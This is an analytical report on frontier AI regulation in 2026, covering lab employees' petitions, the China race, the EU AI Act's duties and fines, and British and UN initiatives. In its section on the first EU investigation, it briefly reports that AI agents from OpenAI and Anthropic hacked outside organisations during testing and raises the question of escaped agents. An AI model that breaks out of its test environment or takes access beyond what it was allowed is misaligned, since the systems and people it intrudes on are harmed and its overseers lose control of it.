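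In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company, whatever its rivals did. He left limits on the rate of progress to a second step, which needed agreement across the industry and help from governments, since some forms of coordination were "legally challenging". This division was sensible, but it postponed the expensive part. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day experiment in November were small unilateral moves towards such limits.

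### Do rules protect the largest firms?

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If audits and risk assessments cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. Large firms could then welcome the rule despite the expense, because it would be a heavier burden on their future competitors.

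Size thresholds like New York's deal with most of the complaint about costs, but by exempting small developers they leave some dangerous models unregulated. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Covering every developer would avoid this but give the large firms an advantage, and it is hard to see a rule that avoids both problems completely.

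Whether a rule is capture also depends on which firms it slows down. A licence or a compulsory audit raises the cost of entering the market, which helps established companies. A waiting period on the most capable new models holds back the leader while others catch up. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against the audits in Amodei's plan than against its speed limit. If Anthropic only wanted protection from start-ups, it would have little reason to ask for the speed limit.

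A company can also benefit from writing the rules itself, even if it then has to follow them. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in several states. If he is right about OpenAI, its calls for regulation look less sincere, but its lobbying would also count against the theory that large labs want audits in order to crush small ones.

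A law that a company supports for selfish reasons may still reduce the danger. Legislators can change the parts of a proposal that favour the company, for instance by leaving audits to a public agency that the labs neither fund nor choose.

### Would China stop?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected to a pause in September because "the Chinese won't pause", and said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". The economist Christian Catalini had asked in July why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. In the first table's terms, a US law fines A but leaves B free to race.

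How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead, which is estimated in months. Amodei wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Meserole testified that the lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6, partly through distillation. Britain's AI Security Institute, also cited in Just Security, found that open-weight models (which anyone can download) trailed closed models in cyber abilities by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. That comparison is between types of model rather than countries, but many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

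These figures complicate Amodei's own argument. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If the United States alone delayed those capabilities by a year while China kept its present speed, even a 12-month lead would be gone. Amodei does propose coordination with China as a third step, along with continued controls on chip exports, but Lifland thinks he still relies too much on an American slowdown. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

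However, China might not keep its present speed if American labs held back. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. To the extent that Chinese labs depend on copying, they would have less to copy if American labs released new models later or to fewer customers. Holding back wouldn't stop Chinese research, and it would work only if all the leading American labs did it, because one comparable model might be enough to copy from.

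The best reply to Bessent is that the July signers wanted an international effort, not an American slowdown alone. Bessent assumed that China would refuse, but nobody can know that until the two governments have negotiated over a specific, verifiable deal. The White House and China have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, though this is much less than agreeing to inspect each other's data centres.

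Chinese reactions so far have not been very encouraging. The technology site Huxiu reported in its headline on the July statement that the employees were demanding that AI brake, which was stronger than what they had asked for. The clearest official response was to Amodei's essay, in September. According to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier* feature, Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", and Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI.

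Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, so a hostile answer was predictable. That answer doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both countries equally. President Trump was not making such an offer, and he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way.

Bessent's claim that nothing else matters also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. If neither country can, an American victory might be as disastrous as a Chinese one, and the second table describes the situation better than the first. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The disagreement with Bessent is therefore partly about how hard alignment is,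 because people who expect it to be easy will worry mainly about who wins.

### What staff stand to gain or lose

Many lab employees own shares in their companies, so regulation could cost them a lot of money. According to Ortutay, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest on record. Its investors were paying for rapid growth. A law that delayed new models could lower the share price, and an employee with most of their wealth in one company would be hurt far more than an ordinary investor.

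Regulation could raise or lower a company's share price, so an employee's support for it is not necessarily a sacrifice and does not prove sincerity. A rule that bound only Anthropic would almost certainly hurt its shareholders, but one that slowed every lab equally might help them, because the labs could spend less on computing power without falling behind one another. Licensing could also make established companies more valuable by keeping new ones out.

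Signing a statement costs employees very little in any case. An employee who owns $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a new law reduced their value by 10 per cent. If that employee's signature raised the chance of the law passing by one in 100,000, the expected cost of signing would be $5. The risk of annoying a manager is probably a bigger deterrent, but that risk was small at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed.

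Staff have interests besides their shares. Stricter rules would give safety researchers more work and higher status, but might delay a capability researcher's favourite project. Voicing concern about safety in public can help a person's reputation in some parts of the industry and harm it in others. Any catastrophe would affect employees too, which gives them a selfish reason to want good rules even if their shares fall.

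The shares probably matter more to which kind of slowdown staff support. An employee can ask for a rule covering all labs without clearly giving up any money, but one who urges their own company to stop alone is asking for something that would cost them a lot. Financial interest and the collective-action argument therefore both favor a rule for all labs, and we can't tell from a signature which of them persuaded the signer. Objecting by resigning costs an employee much more than signing does, because they give up their unvested shares.

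## Do lab researchers want regulation from outside the United States?

Most of the lab employees who have taken a public position have asked the US government to help start work on rules that cover every lab. A much smaller group has asked for an international treaty, and hardly anyone has asked for a foreign law, such as the European Union's AI Act, to restrain American labs.

No known survey has asked lab employees whether they want regulation from outside the United States. The closest is an item in the 2023 governance survey about notifying a suitable government body before deploying a powerful model, but that body could be in any country. The remaining evidence consists of open letters, comments and press reports, which can show that some people at the labs hold a view but not that most of them do.

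The main practical difference between the three wishes is what would happen if Washington refused to take part:

| What staff might want | Could it go ahead without Washington? | Known public support from lab staff |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign law that binds American labs | Yes, for business done in that country | One former Google scientist |
| A treaty or international body | Yes, but it would not bind the United States | At least 32 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
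| An international effort with American backing | No | 1,324 signers by August 2, 2026 |

The numbers in the last column are not comparable because the 1,324 people signed a statement written for lab employees and the 32 signed one aimed at prominent people in many fields.

### Foreign laws

The former Google scientist is Geoffrey Hinton. In June 2025 the European Commission was finishing its Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, more than 40 signatories wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and urged her to resist lobbying that would weaken the rules. They warned that several large developers had cut back on transparency and safety testing while their models became more capable.

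The letter was in effect a request for Europe to hold American labs to strict rules, since most of the largest developers are American. But it is little evidence of what people still working at a lab thought, because Hinton had left Google two years earlier and the other signatories CADE names came from universities and civil society.

Saunders and Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employees who supported SB 1047 in 2024, also mentioned the AI Act, but only to argue for a California law.

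Among current employees, an anonymous signer at Meta came closest to asking for foreign law, writing in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "the governments of the world" should legislate clear guidelines. That would include European governments, but the comment was about AI agents attacking hospitals and schools, not the pace of AI. The signer thought that even moderately capable models could carry out such attacks and that people had exaggerated the security abilities of frontier models. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding oversight immediately but did not say which government should provide it.

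PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) is evidence of British pressure on Google DeepMind, but not that staff in its London office want British rules. In August 2025, 63 parliamentarians from more than ten parties signed the letter, which called on DeepMind to honour its safety commitments. Lord Browne of Ladyton warned of "a dangerous race" if companies like Google treated such promises as optional. The letter's other backers were four civil society organisations, not DeepMind's staff.

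In May 2026, British staff at DeepMind asked Google to recognise two trade unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union. Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the Communication Workers Union as saying that the workers wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military". Fortune (2026) reported that the unions, if recognised, would represent around 1,000 staff tied to the London office. The number who supported the request could be much smaller, and Google said that no vote to unionise had taken place. The workers were using British unions to put pressure on an American company, but they were not asking for a British AI law.

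Anthropic's European management has been more vocal about regulation. In September 2026, Pip White, who heads its business in Britain, Ireland, Northern Europe and Israel, was one of the technology leaders calling for global cooperation on AI rules (Forsdick, 2026, *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*). But White is an executive rather than a researcher, and cooperation between governments differs from stricter law in a single country.

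There is very little direct evidence that current lab researchers want foreign regulation, and little evidence that they oppose it. The July comments accompanied a request to the US government, so commenters had no particular reason to mention EU or UK regulation. An employee satisfied with the EU's AI Act would have had even less reason to write about it, because it was already law.

### The call for red lines

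Support for an international treaty is easier to find. On September 22, 2025, during the UN General Assembly, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signers urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

Several senior people at the labs signed. The launch announcement, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), names Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is listed on the campaign's website but not in the announcement, so he may have signed later. Transformer's *Nobel laureates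 and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the chief executives of the three companies did not sign.

Twenty-eight more people from the same companies appear with their job titles among the initial signers in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. With the four senior figures, that makes 32:

| Employer when they signed | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 17 | Michiel Bakker, Shiraz Butt, Xerxes Dotiwalla, Ian Goodfellow, Zachary Kenton, Victoria Krakovna, Maria Loks-Thompson, Abbas Mehrabian, Robert O'Callahan, Georg Ostrovski, Mary Phuong, Charvi Rastogi, Jonathan Richens, Tom Schaul, Swante Scholz, Alexander Turner, Ziyue Wang |
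| Anthropic | 9 | Jason Clinton, Johannes Gasteiger, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Evan Hubinger, Mike Lambert, Euan Ong, Fabien Roger, Kshitij Sachan, Daniel Ziegler |
| OpenAI | 6 | Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, Leo Gao, Dan Mossing, Jakub Pachocki, Gabriel Wu, Wojciech Zaremba |

Another 11 worked elsewhere at Google. No signer in these two groups listed Meta or xAI as their employer, although Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, signed. Dawn Song signed as a Berkeley professor and was a vice-president at Meta by July 2026.

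Many of the 32 are safety specialists, such as Hubinger and Kenton, who leads a DeepMind team that works on overseeing AI. But the group also includes several software engineers and Pachocki, whose responsibilities at OpenAI go far beyond safety.

More than half of the 32 worked at DeepMind, while all of Google supplied only 17 per cent of the signers in July 2026. DeepMind's staff may be keener on treaties, perhaps because many live in Europe. It is at least as likely that the organisers, one of which is based in Paris, knew more people at DeepMind. The list does not show where anyone lived.

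### What the red-lines signers supported

The campaign's FAQ describes how a treaty might be enforced. Each country would write the treaty's common rules into its own law, license advanced AI systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check that companies and countries complied.

Under this plan, European countries would pass laws that bind American labs within their jurisdictions. Unlike the AI Act, these laws would follow an agreement between states. A lab employee could easily support the plan and still object to Europe acting alone.

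The plan could also go ahead without the United States. The organisers suggest that a "coalition of the willing" might begin, and they cite the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller powers concluded although the largest military powers refused to join. That precedent is less encouraging for AI, because a country that gives up landmines is safer at home whatever the big powers do, while a treaty on frontier AI without the United States would not cover most frontier development. The organisers also warn that their answers may not reflect every signer's views, so we can't assume that the 32 signers would want a treaty without the United States.

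A signature doesn't show support for slowing AI down either. The campaign gives examples of red lines but doesn't endorse any in particular. One example would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A lab could satisfy the literal wording by having a manager approve each round of automated research, which would hardly slow the research. Another example would prohibit systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them, which would be a more serious restriction but is aimed at safety rather than speed.

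The campaign says it held six workshops in five countries during its first six months, with government representatives from the European Union, Britain and elsewhere and with researchers from frontier AI companies. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign wanted by the end of the year. The organisers' own timetable was more modest than the call, as they aimed only to open the way to treaty negotiations by then.

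### The statement on superintelligence

The second big statement of autumn 2025 was shorter and more drastic. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on October 22, called for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in".

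The signers did not say who should impose the ban, and journalists described their demand differently. In its headline, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) describes them as calling on AI labs to halt. Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, which reposts a newsletter, describes them as demanding that governments step in. The text could be consistent with an American law, a treaty or a promise by all the labs. It therefore shows that some staff wanted a very strict limit, but it is not evidence that they wanted a foreign or international one.

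Few lab employees signed. The repost names Leo Gao of OpenAI, who also signed the red-lines call. SiliconANGLE (2025) mentioned two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute later counted 15 current lab staff among the signatories, none of them in corporate leadership. The institute's newsletter listed Meta among the companies whose researchers had signed, but its later count included no current Meta employees. The newsletter may have included former staff, or someone may have left Meta in between.

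The same newsletter put total signatures at almost 65,000, so lab staff made up about one in every 4,000. One developer's chief executive, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai, did sign. Z.ai also backed the red-lines call as an organisation, and its founder, Jie Tang, signed that call as an individual. These signatures are slight evidence against the assumption that Chinese developers would dismiss any joint limit, though they don't commit Z.ai to anything.

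### An effort that starts in Washington

The July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, belongs with the third wish. Its signers asked the U.S. government to "support" an international effort, which could mean one run by another country, but they addressed no other government and proposed no other host. OpenAI took the statement as a call for American leadership and said in its endorsement, quoted by thezvi, that it hoped to contribute to "work led by the U.S. government".

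Christian Ryan, a signer who works at Anthropic, wrote, "As a foreign national, I see a US-supported effort as existential". Ryan thought that the liberties of the free world and everyone's prosperity depended on it. The comment appeared less than seven weeks after the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, so Ryan had a recent example of how American control could go badly for people without American citizenship. We can't tell from one comment what other foreign staff think, but it does show that being foreign, even at the lab affected by the ban, doesn't automatically make someone want foreign regulation.

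Many of the lab employees who support a treaty also support an American-backed effort. At least 19 of the 32 who signed the red-lines call also signed the July statement, including Pachocki, Hubinger, Gao and Krakovna. Mossing signed both too, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. People who signed both may have seen American support as the first step towards a treaty, or they may have been willing to sign anything that might help. The July signers asked for tools rather than a binding agreement, so people who wanted a treaty could sign without giving up that goal.

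### Why some staff look beyond one country

By far the most common reason is that national rules can't bind foreign rivals. Song wrote that any system for pacing AI had to be international because "no single lab or country can pace a frontier" that everyone else is racing towards. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic said, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Chang Sun of OpenAI worried that labs and countries would trade safety for speed because they feared what others might do, and wanted international governance to prevent that. The red-lines organisers similarly called national efforts "fragmented" and AI a "borderless technology" in their launch announcement.

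This argument supports a treaty but gives little reason to rely on European law. The AI Act can apply to Chinese and American companies that sell in Europe, but it can't require China to inspect a data centre in China. Staff who worry mainly about China therefore tend to want talks with China. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, wrote that "China has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance" and that the right response was to work with China.

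Ullas Gargi, who works on trust and safety at Meta, took hope from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. The red-lines organisers cite it too. It is a fair example of rival states solving a shared problem, but companies that gave up the harmful chemicals could still make refrigerators with others, while a lab that gives up the most capable models has no equally profitable substitute.

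A few people gave a second reason, which was that no single government or company should be in charge. The anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country or organization". Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, wanted scientists, engineers and publicly accountable government leaders to decide on safeguards together, because no single private entity could be trusted to do it. William Li of OpenAI thought that the "democratic engagement of international peoples" should steer AI. American leadership is weak on this point, because most of the people AI will affect can't vote in American elections.

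Many more lab employees have objected to specific ways the US government might use AI. In April 2026 hundreds of AI researchers at Google signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified defence work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes them saying that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Earlier that year, according to the red-lines campaign, more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to match Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

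The employees who signed these letters wanted their own employers to turn down certain work. It would be unfair to read that as support for foreign regulation, since someone who distrusts the Pentagon may not trust the European Commission either. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was wary of how *any* government might use such powerful technology.

Commentators often suggest two other reasons, that Washington is deadlocked and that Europe already has a law. Deadlock is a plausible reason, given how little Congress has passed, but none of the July commenters gave it, and their statement proposed building on existing monitoring. Surraco's complaint about relying on voluntary commitments fairly describes federal policy, but she directed it at the industry. Some staff may have given up on Washington since the unenforceable September accord, though there is no public record of them saying so.

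Constantin (2026), a journalist, pointed out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei's September proposals overlapped heavily with rules that Europe had put into law in August 2025, and that Amodei did not mention this. The criticism of Amodei is reasonable, but as evidence about researchers it shows only that the best-known proposal from inside a lab did not use Europe as an example.

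### Why others prefer American leadership

Staff who want Washington to lead have given different reasons. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic wanted labs inside and outside the United States to coordinate, and thought the "democratically elected US government" had a crucial role in administering that coordination. Rathi saw American leadership as a way to make the effort accountable to voters. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI wrote that international coordination "via the government is necessary" because companies' ordinary incentives would otherwise push them to automate AI research faster than was safe.

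Another OpenAI signer, who posts as viemccoy, liked the July statement because it asked the government for something the labs could not do on their own. The signer opposed stopping AI and feared "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The signer might well be more comfortable with a new American effort than with a large international regulator, although the post did not compare the two.

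Jason Wolfe of OpenAI would start with more transparency in the United States, but he also wanted to build the means to verify an international agreement. A practical reason to start there is that most of the leading labs are American, so American rules could reveal much of what they are doing before a treaty is in place.

Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who was more concerned with keeping America's lead, also wanted any slowdown to be enforceable and designed so that countries outside it could not benefit. These aims can conflict, because Chinese negotiators would presumably ask why they should accept a deal meant to preserve an American lead. The more openly American officials pursued that lead, the harder the deal would be to reach.

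Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, would start with only the United States and China, and thought other countries "would obviously be swayed" once those two had committed. Two governments can negotiate faster than 190, but Ball did not explain why the others would follow, and Europe's AI companies have shown some reluctance. In September 2026, Mistral and others rejected Anthropic's call for a slowdown and accused American rivals of using safety to entrench their dominance, according to *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026).

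That dispute also suggests that lab employees who hope Europe will slow AI down may be disappointed. European governments have strict rules on paper, but they also have domestic AI companies that want to catch up. Opinion inside those companies may be as divided as it is in America. One anonymous Mistral employee, for example, had signed the July statement less than two months earlier.

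## What can regulators outside the United States make American labs do?

The European Union can make any American lab that sells models in Europe assess their dangers, report serious incidents and hand over evidence, and can fine a lab that refuses. It has no clear power to stop the same lab from training a more capable model in the United States. Britain has less power than the EU, and the international declarations of late 2026 are not binding.

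### How the AI Act reaches an American company

The AI Act covers American labs because it regulates the models that companies place on the EU market, wherever the models were trained. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available there, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI Office enforces these rules. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there.

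The duties depend largely on how much computation was used in training. The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose" if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can produce language, images or video. Its developer must then document how it built the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, which is roughly the risk that a highly capable model will do widespread harm to health, safety, security, basic rights or society. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

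A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the higher threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it, so the notice may arrive before training ends. The lab can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but the Commission decides. The Act's *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, then requires the lab to:

- test the model, including by attacking its safeguards;
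- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attackers.

These duties are short and general, so the Commission endorsed a Code of Practice that sets out specific ways to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and most leading Western labs have signed. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Labs that follow the Code's safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

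The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and became enforceable on August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), caused some confusion about these dates. Lawmakers adopted it on July 8, and it took effect on July 27. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It did not postpone the rules for frontier models. It also slightly expanded the AI Office's role by making it the only supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

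### Recalls and fines

The AI Office can demand documents from a lab and access to a model so that it can run its own tests. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may also request that a company reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it. On September 11, 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly reminded the labs of this power. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents.

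Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep models off the European market and that the most it can do is impose fines. This seems to contradict Regnier, but the Act partly supports both men. The Commission can request a recall and fine a company that ignores the request, but neither article lets officials remove the model themselves.

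The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps the fine at 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion.

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with turnover below €500 million. New York's largest fine is $3 million, far less than the European penalty.

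Even so, the maximum fine of 3 per cent of annual turnover is only about eleven days' sales. For a fast-growing lab it is less, because the fine is based on the previous year's turnover. If sales have tripled since then, the maximum is less than four days of current sales. A lab that thought a few weeks' lead could decide the race might consider that affordable. The Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it a hearing before imposing the fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

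### The first investigation

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. MLex reports that more than 30 companies received requests.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations during testing. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both labs had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Officials asked, among other things, whether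 the labs run their models in environments the models can't escape.

The investigation could fail because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the model escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't leave a "regulatory black hole" around an escaped agent. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that if the exemption does cover such a test, lawmakers will have to update the Act.

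The AI Office is also small for the job. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

### Do these powers affect the pace of AI?

The Act doesn't require a lab to get permission before it starts training. A company that trains in Texas and never sells in Europe has no duties under these rules. One that does sell in Europe can begin its next model while the AI Office is still reading the report on the last one. The Act could slow a lab indirectly by making it spend time on tests or fix a problem before release, but it doesn't limit how much more capable the next model may be.

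Models that a lab uses only internally are a harder case, and they matter most to people who fear recursive self-improvement. Pistillo (2025) concludes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that whether the Act covers such models "remains an open question". According to the Commission's FAQ, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A regulator could argue that a model which writes most of the code for a lab's next product is essential to that product. The lab could reply that it uses the model solely for scientific research and development, which the Act exempts.

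The Commission told MLex only that internal use "might" qualify and that it would decide case by case. Even a clear statement would not settle the matter, because the Commission's guidelines aren't binding and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. In the meantime, labs can use unreleased models for a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

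The Code does list the ability to automate AI research and development among the sources of systemic risk, so labs that follow the Code have to consider it. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts who advise the European Commission, held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement on October 9, 2026, according to the Commission. Its members include Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. The panel can alert the AI Office to a danger, but it can't order a lab to do anything.

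The most visible effect on speed may be that Europeans get new models later. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) expects some advanced models to launch a few weeks later in the EU than elsewhere while companies complete paperwork. This would slow the spread of AI in Europe but not progress in capabilities, since the lab's own researchers would have the model during the delay.

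Some evidence suggests that European pressure has changed what labs do. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to share Mythos with the EU after months of requests. The Commission could not yet fine a company for refusing access, but the approaching deadline may have influenced Anthropic. Anthropic may also have wanted Europeans to repair the software flaws that Mythos could find. The documents that the two labs volunteered after the hacking incidents are another small example. Both cases involve sharing information, and there is no public evidence that the Act has made any lab train its models more slowly.

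Article 93 might provide a way to do that. If a lab under investigation offers to take steps against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. In principle, a lab could settle a case by offering a waiting period like Anthropic's voluntary 14-day one, and breaking the promise could then be expensive. But the lab would have to offer first, and no lab is known to have done so.

American politics makes a harsh EU penalty less likely. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, warned in Bertuzzi's article that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as "an attack on US commercial interests". His warning is credible, since Stan reports that Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google under a different law. At a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, the administration urged other countries not to copy Europe's approach, and Musk told the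 audience that in the EU new things are "generally default illegal". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, replied in Axios' *EU tech chief* that the United States was arriving at many of the same safeguards through state laws and court cases. Her description fits the states' disclosure rules, but the similarity won't necessarily protect the EU from tariffs if the Commission fines an American lab a billion euros.

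### Britain's testers and the Manchester Compact

Britain has a respected government body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute, but no AI statute that requires labs to give it access to their models. Labs cooperate because they value the institute's expertise or its goodwill, and they could stop doing so. The government founded it as the AI *Safety* Institute and later renamed it, which CSIS sees as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety.

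That expertise is also hard to keep. Chris Canal, who runs an AI testing company and has worked with the British government, told Axios (*Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*) that several officials had abruptly left for jobs at OpenAI in the middle of joint projects. Such departures hurt a voluntary system more than they would a legal one, because a voluntary system depends on testers doing work that the labs can't easily do themselves.

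Because Google DeepMind is based in London, the British Parliament could regulate its research directly, whereas the EU mainly regulates what American companies sell. Google could move the work to California, but it would risk losing researchers who wanted to stay.

The British government has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction, and called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham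 will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee had asked for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The G20 cannot legislate, so even a successful G20 compact would need national laws to bind any company, and Britain would not have prepared its own if it waited for the compact. The Trump administration would also have to agree to the compact, and it has used the G20 to argue against European-style regulation.

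### The Paris Call and the UN's deadline

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to have models tested by outsiders "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the text is too weak. That is hard to dispute, because the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and "where appropriate" lets signatories decide whether to test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

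Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN includes almost every country, so it avoids the Paris Call's problem of missing members. But a Secretary-General can only ask, and a year is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections. The shared alerts promised in Paris may be more useful in the short run, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both had serious incidents and could start sending alerts immediately.

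### What a verified slowdown would need

None of these initiatives explains how one country would know that another had slowed down. The most detailed public answer is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A slowdown would need most of the same arrangements, but with limits that rose on an agreed schedule.

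The parties would first need a limit they could measure. Nobody has a reliable meter for how dangerous a model is, so the draft limits the computing used to train it. Its thresholds are much lower than those in existing laws:

| Training computation above | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 operations | The EU generally treats the model as general-purpose |
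| 10^24 operations | MIRI's draft bans the training run |
| 10^25 operations | The EU presumes systemic risk |
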